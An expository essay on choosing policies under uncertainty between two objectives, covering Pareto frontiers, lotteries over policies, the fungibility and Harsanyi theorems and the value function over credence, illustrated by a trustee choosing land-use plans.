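# Acting under uncertainty between two objectives: achievable expected utility and the tradeoff frontier

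## Policies, two objectives and the frontier between them

Decision theory usually takes an agent's objective as given and studies how the agent should pursue it when the facts are uncertain. The agent can also be uncertain about the objective itself. It may know its options well but have to act before anyone can say which of two conflicting goals is right. Each option then has a score on each objective, and only some pairs of scores are achievable. These pairs limit the expected utility the agent can achieve, whatever probability it gives each objective. The edge of this set matters most, because there the agent can do better on one objective only by doing worse on the other.

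Suppose a landowner leaves her estate in trust "for the good of the valley" and dies without explaining the phrase. The trustee knows she meant either that the land should feed the villages or that it should shelter the wildlife, but can never find out which. The court supervising the trust has approved five plans, and the trustee can't adopt only part of a plan. Advisers have given each plan two scores from 0 to 10, one for food and one for wildlife.

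| Plan | What happens to the land | Food | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crops on every field | 10 | 0 |
| B | Crops, except on the lower fields if curlews nest there | 8 | 6 |
| E | Half crops, half hay meadow with a late cut | 5 | 7 |
| C | Mostly wet meadow with light grazing | 3 | 9 |
| D | No farming at all | 0 | 10 |

### From outcomes to value pairs

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The trustee's two objectives are both utility functions. U1 scores outcomes by the food they bring the villages, and U2 scores them by the wildlife they shelter. A plan's outcome also depends on weather and birds, so the plan has an expected utility under each objective, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

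Under Plan B, the trustee surveys the lower fields in the first spring. The probability that curlews nest there is one half. If they do, the trustee leaves the fields unploughed, and the outcome rates 6 for food and 9 for wildlife. If they do not, the trustee ploughs, and the outcome rates 10 for food and 3 for wildlife. The averages are (6 + 10)/2 = 8 for food and (9 + 3)/2 = 6 for wildlife, as in the table.

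A policy specifies what the agent does after every observation it might make. *A fungibility theorem*, an essay on how one person should combine several values, describes someone choosing a single policy today for the rest of their life, with a response to every sequence of observations they might make. A policy's two expected utilities, written (u1, u2), are its value pair. The achievable set contains the value pairs of all available policies. For the trustee, this set so far consists of five points.

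A value pair depends on the trustee's beliefs at the time. Once the trustee has found nests, B is worth (6, 9) instead of (8, 6). According to the essay, Wei Dai and other commenters raised the related worry that a policy can be an improvement on every objective under today's beliefs but not under yesterday's, and it is unclear which beliefs should count. For a trustee who picks one plan at the start and keeps to it, the initial beliefs are the ones that matter.

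Now the doubt about the will. The trustee's credence p is the probability, in the trustee's own judgement, that U1 is the right objective, which leaves 1 − p for U2. If U1 is right the policy is worth u1, and if U2 is right it is worth u2, so its expected utility for the doubtful trustee is

p·u1 + (1 − p)·u2.

At p = 0.5 the formula gives 7 for plan B, 6 for C and E, and 5 for A and D. It requires a point of food and a point of wildlife to be comparable in size, which is a substantial assumption. It also requires that the landowner's intention affects how much an outcome is worth but has no influence on the harvest or the curlews, and that nothing the trustee observes is evidence of what she intended.

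### Dominance and the frontier

Some policies can be compared without a credence. If the court approved a sixth plan worth (7, 5), the trustee could ignore it, because B does better for both food and wildlife. One policy dominates another when it does at least as well on both objectives and better on at least one. This test assumes only that more of one objective, with the other unchanged, is an improvement. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, a review of methods for planning with several goals at once, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) find it hard to think of a sensible way of combining objectives that violates this assumption.

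None of the five approved plans dominates another, because the food score falls and the wildlife score rises at each step down the table. The value pairs of the undominated policies form the tradeoff frontier, which most authors call the Pareto frontier after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. At this stage, all five points are on it.

A frontier always exists when there are finitely many policies, but it may not when there are infinitely many. For example, if policy n is worth (10 − 1/n, 5) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each policy is dominated by the next, so none is on the frontier. A frontier must exist if the achievable set is closed and bounded, a condition that *proof of fungibility theorem* adds to the essay's argument. Roughly, this means that the scores cannot grow without limit, and that some policy reaches any point that the policies' scores approach.

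### Drawing lots between policies

The trustee need not pick a plan outright. Nothing stops the trustee from putting slips of paper in a hat, drawing one, and carrying out the plan written on it. This is a lottery over policies, and it counts as a policy too. Its value pair is the average of the value pairs in the hat, weighted by their chances. With a 40 per cent chance of B and a 60 per cent chance of C, the trustee can expect

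- for food, 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5;
- for wildlife, 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.8.

Plan E is worth (5, 7). The lottery matches E on food and beats it on wildlife, so the lottery dominates E, although neither B nor C does so alone. Any lottery between B and C that gives B a chance from two fifths to two thirds dominates E.

As the chance of B rises from 0 to 1, the lottery's value pair moves along the straight line from C to B. The same holds for any two policies, and for lotteries between lotteries, which are themselves lotteries over policies. Lotteries therefore expand the achievable set to its convex hull, the smallest region that contains the original points and the straight line between any two points in the region. For the trustee, the hull is a four-sided figure with corners at A, B, C and D, and E lies inside it. The frontier now consists of three straight pieces, from A to B, from B to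 C and from C to D. Only lotteries between neighbouring corners lie on it. For example, an even chance of A or C is worth (6.5, 4.5), which B dominates.

A frontier is bowed out where it lies beyond the straight line between its ends, straight where it lies on that line, and dented where it lies inside it. These terms are less ambiguous than "convex" and "concave", which different authors use in opposite senses. Without lotteries, the five plans have a dent at E, between B and C. Allowing lotteries replaces every such dent with a straight line.

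Whether the trustee should draw lots is a separate question. Chernoff and Moses (1959), in the statistics textbook *Elementary Decision Theory*, admit that there is something disconcerting about an action that depends on an irrelevant coin. They answer that a strategy should be judged by its expected consequences, however the agent came to select it. Roijers and colleagues see no reason to exclude chance in most applications, but they think a coin toss may be inappropriate where the policy determines a patient's treatment. This objection has some force for the trustee too. The lottery has an expected value of (5, 7.8) before the draw, but afterwards the valley gets either B or C, neither of which delivers (5, 7.8).

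Lotteries are hard to forbid, though, because a policy may respond to any observation, including a meaningless one. A trustee who could write new plans might follow B if the first car past the gate has an even number plate and C if it has an odd one, which amounts to tossing a coin. In *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, Börgers (2023) assumes that the decision maker has a randomising device, because otherwise pure noise would enlarge the set of options and so appear useful as information.

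An agent that makes many small decisions can often get close to the hull without randomizing, by alternating between actions. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) each time. If each reward counts for nine tenths as much as the one before it, always taking the balanced action is worth (10, 10) in total. Alternating between the two lopsided actions is worth about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates it. Tossing a fair coin once at the start to choose one lopsided action, then always taking it, is worth (15, 15) in expectation. The trustee has a single large decision to make, and the court will not allow alternating between the plans.

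### Supported and unsupported policies

No other plan on the court's list dominates E, but a lottery does. The usual way to mark this difference is to rank policies by a weighted sum of U1 and U2, where neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. A policy is supported if it has the highest sum for some choice of weights, and unsupported otherwise.

Policy A ranks first when all the weight is on food (U1), D when it is all on wildlife (U2), and B when the weights are equal. With 0.3 on food and 0.7 on wildlife, C ranks first with a score of 7.2, ahead of D at 7 and B at 6.6. A, B, C and D are therefore supported, since each ranks first under some weighting.

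E never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. An even chance of B or C is worth (5.5, 7.5), half a point more than E on each objective. Since the weights add up to one, the lottery's weighted sum exceeds E's by exactly 0.5. The lottery's sum is the average of B's and C's, so at least one of those two sums must exceed E's by at least 0.5.

A credence is a pair of weights, p and 1 − p. It follows that a trustee who maximises expected utility never has a reason to choose E, at any p, and this holds even if the court forbids drawing lots. The lottery serves as a device in the proof and nobody has to carry it out. Nor would such a trustee gain anything by using one. At p = 0.5 the lottery with 40 per cent on B is worth 6.4, which lies between C's 6 and B's 7, and the trustee does better by simply taking B. Roijers and colleagues prove the corresponding result for repeated decisions: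 when the agent ranks policies by a weighted sum, policies without any randomness suffice. (Their vocabulary can mislead here. They use "undominated" for a policy that is optimal at some weights, so that with weighted sums the word means what "supported" means above, and they have "Pareto front" for the policies that no other dominates.)

Someone may still want E, for example if the court rules that whichever plan the trustee carries out must score at least 5 for food and at least 7 for wildlife. B fails on wildlife and C on food. The lottery meets both minimums on average, but the trustee ends up with either B or C and so is certain to fall short of one of them. That leaves only E. Such a rule ranks policies by something other than a weighted sum, and whether it makes sense depends on why there are two objectives.

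### What the two objectives stand for

In the trustee's problem, only one of the two objectives is right, and nobody can tell which. Here p is a probability, and it would change if evidence about the landowner's intention turned up. If she meant food, plan B is worth 8 and its 6 points of wildlife are worth nothing. The weighted sum is the expected utility of someone who does not know which score counts. A floor under both scores is hard to justify, because one of the floors protects something of no value.

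If the will instead read "for food and for wildlife", the table and the frontier would stay the same, but both scores would count, and p would be a weight that says how much a point of food matters relative to a point of wildlife. That weight would change with priorities or prices, but not with evidence about what the landowner had in mind. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport authority that wants short journeys and little pollution, and that pays for its pollution in credits whose market price fluctuates. The authority may do best to work out in advance a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every price, then pick from the set once it knows the day's price. *A fungibility theorem* applies the same idea to a person who cares about their own welfare, their family's, and that of all mammals. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which that person should trade one value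 for the other.

When both objectives count, the weighted sum is open to dispute, as it was not for the doubtful trustee. In another of the survey's examples, a mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with some of both. The mixed site yields so little that it is unsupported, but the owner prefers it because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. Roijers and colleagues infer that the owner is combining the two objectives, perhaps unknowingly, by a rule other than a weighted sum, and they do not call this a mistake. The argument against E, which was decisive for someone with a credence, applies to a person with such a rule only if that person is also content with lotteries.

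The numbers can also describe two people. Suppose the landowner leaves the estate to two heirs, one who cares only about food and one who cares only about wildlife, and the trustee acts for both. Then u1 is the first heir's expected utility and u2 is the second's. A plan is dominated if the trustee could make one heir better off without making the other worse off. Here p is the priority given to the first heir's interests, not anyone's probability, and it may come from a contract, bargaining power or an idea of fairness.

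The likeness to the other cases is less exact when two people disagree about facts as well as goals. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the parties share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a policy that dominance cannot rule out maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that this result fails when the parties' beliefs differ. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) derives a recursion that replaces it for a machine with two owners. The machine must judge each owner's prospects by that owner's own beliefs, and the weights must shift over time in proportion to how well each owner's beliefs predicted what the machine has observed.

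Suppose the heirs start with equal weight, the food heir thinks a wet spring 80 per cent likely, and the wildlife heir thinks it 20 per cent likely. If the spring is wet, the food heir's weight rises to 0.8 and the wildlife heir's falls to 0.2. If it is dry, the reverse happens. The heirs have in effect bet control of the estate on the weather, and both can welcome the bet beforehand because each expects to win. The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in the light of evidence, but nobody has learnt anything about which heir's goal is right.

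The three situations share a diagram, and authors move between them freely. White and Kim did so deliberately in 1980. According to Roijers and colleagues, they took a planning problem with several objectives and rewrote it as one with a single true objective that the agent cannot identify. The agent observes its surroundings fully but learns nothing about the true objective. For problems with a finite number of steps, the best policy at each belief in the rewritten problem is the best policy at the corresponding weights in the original, so methods for one problem can solve the other. Beliefs and weights still mean different things, since a belief gives the probability that each objective is the true one, while the weights set how much of one objective is worth giving up for another.

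### The statistician's two states of nature

Statisticians had drawn the same picture well before then. Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onwards recast statistics as a theory of decisions. *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory* (Furtado, 2022) describes the structure of that theory. The decision maker does not know the value of a parameter, or state of the world, but sees a signal and follows a rule that assigns an action to each possible signal. Every rule has an expected utility at each value of the parameter, so if there are two possible values, the two expected utilities form a value pair. The paper also compares a rule's expected utilities to a basket of goods, in which the expected utility at each parameter value is the quantity of one good. This comparison helps explain why a problem about ignorance and a problem about having several wants can have a similar mathematical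 form.

Chernoff and Moses work through a small example. A Mr. Nelson, visiting a town with violent rainstorms, must dress without knowing whether the day will be dry or wet. He can wear a light outfit, add a raincoat, or wear a raincoat, boots and hat and carry an umbrella. With these three choices he loses 0, 1 and 3 units of utility respectively on a dry day, and 5, 3 and 2 on a wet day. Before choosing, he can check a rain indicator that reads fair, dubious or foul. A strategy assigns one of the three outfits to each reading, so there are 27 strategies. Chernoff and Moses plot each strategy's expected loss on a dry day against its expected loss on a wet day. Smaller losses are better, so the good strategies are at the lower left.

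Simple dominance removes 19 of the 27 strategies. One of the remaining eight, the counterpart of plan E, is to wear the light outfit when the indicator shows fair and the full outfit otherwise. Its expected losses are 1.20 on dry days and 2.60 on wet days. Two of the others have losses of (0.70, 2.90) and (1.30, 2.50). Choosing the first of these with probability one quarter and the second with probability three quarters gives (1.15, 2.60). This lottery has a lower expected loss on dry days and the same on wet days, so it dominates the counterpart of plan E, although no single strategy does.

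Nelson's problem corresponds to the trustee's if "the day is dry" is replaced with "U1 is right", "the day is wet" with "U2 is right", and losses with gains. However, Nelson's indicator gives some information about the weather, since it shows fair on 60 per cent of dry days and 20 per cent of wet ones, whereas nothing the trustee can observe gives any information about the landowner's intention. The trustee's problem is the special case in which the unknown state affects only the payoff. The general two-state theory covers both problems. Börgers, whose notes follow a chapter of David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick's *Theory of Games and Statistical Decisions* (1954), compares indicators of differing quality by their achievable sets.

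The literatures have separate words for nearly everything.

| Two candidate objectives | Statistical decision theory | Planning with several objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | State of nature, parameter | Objective |
| Policy | Strategy, decision rule | Policy |
| Value pair | Expected losses, risk vector | Value vector |
| Credence | Prior probability | Weight |
| Lottery over policies | Mixed or randomised strategy | Mixture policy |
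| Undominated | Admissible | Pareto optimal |
| Supported | Bayes strategy | On the convex hull |

### The ideal point

The highest achievable expected value of U1 is M1 = 10, with plan A, and that of U2 is M2 = 10, with plan D. The pair (M1, M2), here (10, 10), is the ideal point. No policy available to the trustee reaches it. Only A scores 10 for food, and A scores 0 for wildlife. A lottery that gives any other plan a chance has an expected food score below 10. The totals also rule out the ideal point, whose scores add up to 20. The highest total for any plan is 14, from plan B, and a lottery's expected total is an average of the plans' totals, so it cannot exceed 14.

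The ideal point is attainable exactly when some single policy is best for both objectives. This can happen by luck, for example if the wildlife is the bees that the crops need. It also happens whenever the decision divides into parts that do not compete. If the landowner had left two estates, one fit only for crops and one fit only for birds, the trustee could run each in the best way for its purpose without affecting the other. When the ideal point is attainable, the frontier is a single point, and the credence doesn't matter because the same policy is best at every p. The objectives conflict only when they share a resource, such as the one set of fields in the valley, or when they are so opposed that success at one is failure at the other.

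In an exercise by Chernoff and Moses, a crystal ball replaces Nelson's indicator. With it, he would wear the light outfit on every dry day and the full one on every wet day, for losses of 0 and 2. This is the ideal point of his problem, and none of his 27 strategies can reach it. A letter from the landowner would help the trustee in the same way. With the letter, the trustee would run plan A or plan D, depending on its contents, and score 10 either way. Without it, the trustee has to commit the land first, and A and D are the two plans that score nothing if the guess is wrong.

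## Does every undominated policy maximise a weighted sum?

When the trustee may draw lots, the frontier consists of plans A, B, C and D and the lotteries between neighbouring plans, and each of these has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. More generally, if the achievable set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, every undominated policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives with no negative weights. *A fungibility theorem* presents this result and credits it to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. At least one weight must also be positive, a condition the essay omits. A commenter pointed out that if every weight is zero, all policies tie for the maximum.

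The fungibility theorem is meant to give people a reason to maximise expected utility even if they do not already do so. The usual argument rests on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some function. That theorem does not apply to someone who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. Any utility function such a person adopted would override one of these preferences. Under the fungibility theorem, if a person's policy maximises no weighted sum of the things they value, another policy dominates it.

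The theorem assumes that each policy has one number per objective, that the agent wants more of each, and that the achievable set is convex, which it is if the agent can choose lotteries over policies. The number of objectives must be finite, though there can be infinitely many policies. The agent doesn't need a credence or an overall ranking of policies.

### A proof with two objectives

With two objectives, the proof can be drawn on a two-dimensional graph. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) uses the same construction for two welfare scores.

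Take an undominated policy worth (a, b), and mark every pair (x, y) with x > a and y > b, achievable or not. These pairs fill a quadrant above and to the right of (a, b). No achievable pair lies in the quadrant, because it would dominate the policy. The quadrant and the achievable set are therefore two convex regions with no point in common. By a basic result of geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem, a straight line runs between any two such regions, though either may touch it. The line has an equation

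w1·x + w2·y = k,

where w1 and w2 are not both zero. Choose their signs so that the sum is at most k for every achievable pair and at least k for every pair in the quadrant.

Neither weight can be negative. If w1 were negative, moving far enough right inside the quadrant would push the sum below k. If w2 were negative, moving far enough up would do the same.

The policy's weighted sum is at most k because the policy is achievable. It is also at least k, because the quadrant contains pairs arbitrarily close to (a, b), all with sums of at least k. So the policy lies on the line, with a sum of exactly k, and no achievable policy has a higher sum.

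For plan B, worth (8, 6), one such line is x + y = 14, and several others also work. A lottery with a 40 per cent chance of B and a 60 per cent chance of C is worth (5, 7.8). The only such line for the lottery is 3x + 5y = 54, which also passes through B and C. The lottery therefore maximises a weighted sum, but only in a tie with B and C.

The theorem fails without lotteries, and plan E is the counterexample. No approved plan lies in the quadrant beyond (5, 7), but no line separates that quadrant from all five plans, because E doesn't have the highest weighted sum under any choice of weights.

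### Policies that need a zero weight

Conversely, a policy that maximises a weighted sum must be undominated if both weights are positive, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If one weight is zero, the policy may be dominated. Suppose the court approved another plan, with crops on every field and nest boxes along the hedges, worth (10, 2). This plan dominates A, but with all the weight on food, both score 10 and tie for first place. A trustee who was certain that the landowner meant food would have no reason to prefer the plan with nest boxes.

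Critch and Russell write that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum with nonnegative weights. The "if" half needs positive weights. When the nest boxes arrive, A still maximises food, which is a sum with zero weight on the other objective, but it is no longer Pareto-optimal by their definition. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* avoids the problem with a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal unless another is better on both objectives.

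*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact condition for a closed convex set. Policies are first ranked by a weighted sum, in which some weights may be zero. Those that tie for first place are then ranked by a second weighted sum, and so on. A policy is undominated if and only if it remains after some such sequence that ends with a round in which every weight is positive. The sequence never needs more rounds than there are objectives. In the example, ranking by food alone leaves A, the nest-box plan and the lotteries between them, and any positive weights then select the nest-box plan.

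Some undominated policies maximise a weighted sum only if one objective gets zero weight. But when the agent chooses among finitely many policies and lotteries over them, every undominated lottery maximises a sum with strictly positive weights. This follows from a more general theorem in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010). On the court's original list, for instance, A ranks first with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

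On a curved frontier, an undominated point may not maximise any weighted sum that gives both objectives positive weight. Suppose the achievable pairs fill a quarter of a disc, with x and y at least 0 and x² + y² at most 100. Nothing dominates (10, 0), but if the second objective has any positive weight, some point a little further along the arc has a higher sum. As that weight shrinks towards zero, the best point approaches (10, 0). It is about (9.95, 1) when the weights are in the ratio 10 to 1, and about (9.9995, 0.1) when the ratio is 100 to 1.

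Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that if the achievable set is convex, closed and bounded, every undominated point either maximises a weighted sum with positive weights or is a limit of points that do. With two objectives, only the two ends of the frontier can fail to maximise such a sum, because an undominated policy that maximises a weighted sum only when one objective has zero weight must be the best available on the other.

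Che and colleagues show that with two objectives, a limit of points that each maximise a positively weighted sum is always undominated, but with three objectives it may be dominated. With infinitely many objectives, an undominated point may have no such maximisers near it, and Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024) construct a convex set containing such a point in *ABB theorems*.

### Harsanyi's theorem

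The version of Harsanyi's theorem that Critch and Russell use, for parties with shared beliefs, is nearly the same as the fungibility theorem. Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem starts from a stronger assumption. It requires a society's ranking of lotteries over outcomes, like each individual's, to fit a utility function. It also requires that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, society does too. It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant.

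Suppose the trustee ranks all policies by the expected value of an overall utility function W. Two policies with the same value pair must be equally good, since each is at least as good as the other on both objectives, so W depends only on the value pair. The W of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the W of its components, so W changes at a constant rate along any straight line between two pairs. W must therefore have the form w1·u1 + w2·u2 + constant. Unanimity rules out negative weights, because an improvement in food alone can't make a policy worse.

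Harsanyi assumes an overall utility function, which the fungibility theorem does not, and reaches the stronger conclusion that the same weights apply to every comparison. If the court withdrew plan B, a trustee with Harsanyi's fixed weights would apply them to the remaining plans. The fungibility theorem guarantees only that some weights fit the choice from one achievable set, not that the same weights fit the choice from another.

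### Different menus, different weights

Wei Dai raised this gap as an objection in the discussion below the essay. A decision procedure that picks one option from every possible menu might always pick an undominated option and still match no single pair of weights. For example, the trustee might pick A if the court offered only A and B, and D if it offered only C and D. Neither pick is dominated on its own menu, but choosing A over B requires a food weight of at least three quarters, and choosing D over C requires one of at most one quarter.

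The essay's author replied that an agent should judge its procedure in advance, using a prior over the menus it might face. Suppose the two menus are equally likely. The trustee's procedure is then worth the average of A and D, or (5, 5). Picking B from the first menu and C from the second is worth (5.5, 7.5), which is better on both objectives. Viewed in advance, the agent makes a single decision about what to do with every menu, and the theorem applies to that decision.

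Wei Dai accepted the reply but thought that the same problem arose with priors over menus. A procedure can take the prior as its input and choose an undominated plan for all the menus together, yet imply different weights under different priors. Suppose the trustee always maximises the lower of the two expected scores. If the menu is certain to be B and C, the trustee mixes them to get (6.75, 6.75), which maximises a weighted sum only if food has a weight of three eighths. If the menu is equally likely to offer A and B or to offer C and D, the best plan is to toss a coin between A and B on the first menu and take C on the second. This plan gives expected scores of (6, 6), which maximise a weighted sum only if food has a weight of three quarters.

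Wei Dai concluded that wanting to avoid dominated policies is not a reason to decide by maximising a weighted sum. Someone who has to work out the whole frontier before choosing the weights has already done the optimising, so the weights add nothing. The two of them came to agree that an agent whose policy happens to maximise a function need not have computed expected values to find that policy.

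How much this matters depends on what the weights mean. When two heirs bargain, it is normal for the implied weights to shift with the available options. For a trustee in doubt about the will, the weights are probabilities. The probability that the landowner meant food should not rise from three eighths to three quarters because the court might offer different plans, unless the court's choice of plans is evidence of what she wanted.

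### Fairness and other reasons to toss a coin

A lottery's weighted sum is never higher than that of its best component. The economist Peter Diamond challenged this feature of Harsanyi's theory in 1967. Commenters on the essay discuss a similar case, in which Alice and Bob both want the last sweet. Giving it to Alice is worth (1, 0), giving it to Bob is worth (0, 1), and tossing a coin is worth (0.5, 0.5). Many people think tossing the coin is strictly better than handing the sweet to either child.

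This example is consistent with the fungibility theorem. The coin toss is undominated, and with equal weights it ties with the other two options at 0.5, but no weights make it strictly best. Someone who strictly prefers it is not ranking the options by a weighted sum of the children's shares, so they reject Harsanyi's assumption about the overall ranking.

One answer is to describe the outcomes in more detail. A history in which Alice wins a coin toss differs from one in which somebody favours her, and a utility function over whole histories can rate the first more highly. Wei Dai replied that this would undermine the convexity premise. If the toss itself has value, the value of a lottery is no longer the average of the values of its components. The essay's author agreed, and stipulated that the agent has a source of randomness that makes no difference to any of its values, as though the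 agent and its coin were outside the world. The theorem therefore doesn't cover people who care about how they reach a decision as well as about the result.

Another commenter gave a case in which choosing the dominant option is a mistake. A person needs both food and water, and survives for roughly as many days as they have units of whichever is scarcer. They can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 units of each. Tossing a coin between the first two options gives an expected 500 units of each, so it dominates the third. But the person would then die after about a day, whereas the third option would keep them alive for about 100. Others replied that this person really values survival, so survival should have been listed in place of food and water. The commenter agreed that everything should reduce to a single utility function, but argued that it need not be a weighted sum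 of the values someone starts with. The theorem is a poor guide when the importance of one objective depends on how well the agent does on the other.

Both cases matter to a trustee who acts for two heirs or has to serve both goals, but they cause no trouble for the trustee who is unsure what the will means, since only one of the two scores counts there.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

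The example of the heirs who disagreed about the spring weather showed that fixed weights can fail when beliefs differ. The convexity argument still applies to the heirs. Each policy has a pair of expected utilities, one for each heir, calculated with that heir's own beliefs, and lotteries still average these pairs. An undominated policy therefore maximises some weighted sum at the start. The failure comes from applying the same weights again after an observation.

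To see why, take a single observation o, to which the parties give probabilities P1(o) and P2(o). The weighted sum at the start is a total over all possible observations, and each contributes

w1·P1(o)·E1[U1 | o] + w2·P2(o)·E2[U2 | o],

where E1[U1 | o] is the first party's expected utility once o has occurred. A policy can respond to each observation separately, so the best policy makes each of these terms as large as possible. After o, the effective weights are w1·P1(o) and w2·P2(o). *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* extends this to any number of steps, with P1 and P2 now the probabilities that each party's beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, given its actions.

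In Critch and Russell's main example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will be red or green, and neither of them cares which, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each of them expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it always cuts the cake in half, each gets only 20.

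A robot that applied fixed weights to the two utilities after seeing the cake could not follow the better policy. With more than two thirds of the weight on Alice, it would always give her the whole cake, and with less than one third, it would always give it to Bob. In between, it would cut the cake in half. At exactly one third or two thirds, it could choose between two of these divisions, even according to the cake's colour, but one of the two people would still expect a utility of at most 20. A robot whose weights shift can follow the better policy. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio to nine to one in Alice's favour, and she gets all of it.

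The example relies on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must each know what the other believes and still disagree. If Alice suspected that Bob had seen something she had not, she should revise her prediction. They must also honour the arrangement after the cake appears, even though one of them will have lost.

The proof in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* replaces the two parties with one agent who faces a made-up uncertainty. With probability w1, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the right one, and with probability w2, the same is true of Bob. The shifting weights are this agent's updated probabilities. Critch considers it unnatural to interpret them as beliefs, because evidence about the colour of a cake would then count as evidence about whose goals are correct. He adds that if people work roughly like this, the shift may feel like discovering the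 answer to a moral question.

### Parties who cannot make up their minds

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that each person can compare any two lotteries. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) drop this assumption and give each person a set of utility functions. A person finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees, and otherwise may reserve judgement.

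Danan, Gajdos and Tallon applied the usual unanimity condition to such people in 2015. Roughly, they found that each of society's utility functions must be a weighted sum that takes one function from each person's set. Society can still ignore some of the functions. Suppose the food heir can't decide whether grain or meat matters more, and has a utility function for each. The trustee could combine the grain function with the wildlife heir's and never consider meat.

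Kurata and Nakamura add a second condition, that society must not find one lottery at least as good as another if nobody does. Assuming that there are two outcomes that all the functions rank in the same order, they prove that however we take one utility function from each person, some weighted sum of those functions must then be one of society's utility functions. When everyone has the same set of functions, the two conditions together force society to adopt exactly that set. They do not force the trustee to listen to both heirs, however, because some weights may be zero. A trustee who simply follows the wildlife heir satisfies both conditions.

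Carroll's theorem covers the related case where the planner has only partial knowledge of the parties' utilities, though the parties may know their own. Suppose there are finitely many policies, and each party's possible utility functions form a convex set that excludes its boundary. If no other lottery is certain to dominate the planner's choice, that choice maximises a positively weighted sum of some utilities that fit what the planner knows. Carroll also shows that this can fail with infinitely many policies. Let a policy be a number x from 0 to 1, worth ax − bx² to a single person, where a and b are positive but unknown. No other choice is certain to beat x = 0, because b may be very large. Yet for any particular a and b, a small enough positive x is better than 0.

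### Where the weights come from

The fungibility theorem guarantees that an undominated policy maximises some weighted sum, but the weights need not match the agent's beliefs. Suppose the trustee thinks it equally likely that the landowner meant food or wildlife, and carries out plan D. This is consistent with the theorem, because no plan or lottery dominates D, and D has the highest weighted sum for any food weight up to one quarter. But at p = 0.5, plan D has an expected utility of 5, while plan B has one of 7.

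An observer also cannot recover the trustee's credence from the choice of plan, even if the trustee maximises expected utility, because B has the highest weighted sum for any food weight from three eighths to three quarters. The theorem excludes very little. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* gives the extreme example of a policy that maximises one party's utility with no regard for the other's, which can be Pareto optimal even though no two nations would be expected to agree to it. To rule out D at even odds, the trustee must also assume that the weight on each objective should equal the probability that it is the right one.

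## The best expected utility at each credence

Suppose the trustee does assume this, so that the weight on food is the credence p. Every plan then has an expected utility that depends on p, and the highest of these is the best the trustee can expect. The value function V(p) is that highest figure at each credence:

V(p) = the maximum, over all available policies, of p·u1 + (1 − p)·u2.

### A straight line for each policy

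A policy's value pair (u1, u2) does not depend on what the trustee believes about the will. The policy's expected utility, u2 + p·(u1 − u2), is therefore a straight line in p with slope u1 − u2, running from u2 at p = 0 to u1 at p = 1.

| Plan | Expected utility at credence p | Slope | Best for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 − 10p | −10 | from 0 to 0.25 |
| C | 9 − 6p | −6 | from 0.25 to 0.375 |
| E | 7 − 2p | −2 | never |
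| B | 6 + 2p | 2 | from 0.375 to 0.75 |
| A | 10p | 10 | from 0.75 to 1 |

On a graph of all five lines, V is the highest line at each p. It follows D's line up to p = 0.25, C's up to 0.375, B's up to 0.75, and A's after that. Two plans tie at each switch, so the first switch is where 10 − 10p = 9 − 6p. E's line is never the highest, and it comes closest at p = 0.375, where E is worth 6.25 and B and C are each worth 6.75.

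V is the upper envelope of the lines. Since a lottery is never worth more than its best component, V is the same whether or not the court lets the trustee draw lots.

An upper envelope of straight lines is always convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The policy that is best at a credence between two others has a straight-line graph, so its value at the middle credence, which equals V there, is a weighted average of its values at the outer two. V is at least as high as that policy's value at both outer credences, so the same weighted average of V's outer values is at least V's middle value. For the trustee, V is 7.5 at credences 0.25 and 0.75, but only 7 at 0.5.

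With finitely many policies, V is also piecewise linear. The same is true with infinitely many policies if some finite set of them includes a best policy for every credence. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best weighted total of several rewards is convex and piecewise linear in the weights. If the achievable pairs fill the quarter disc of radius 10, V(p) is the smooth curve 10·√(p² + (1 − p)²), and the best policy shifts gradually as p changes.

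### Slopes and switching points

On each straight piece, the slope of V is u1 − u2 for the policy that is best there. The trustee's slopes are −10, −6, 2 and 10. They can only increase from left to right because V is convex, so as p rises the trustee moves to plans that favour food more heavily. Each plan is best on one unbroken range of credences, so a plan that is best at both 0.4 and 0.7 is best everywhere between them. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, use the same fact for any finite number of possible states, where the beliefs at which a given action is best form a convex region and V is linear inside it.

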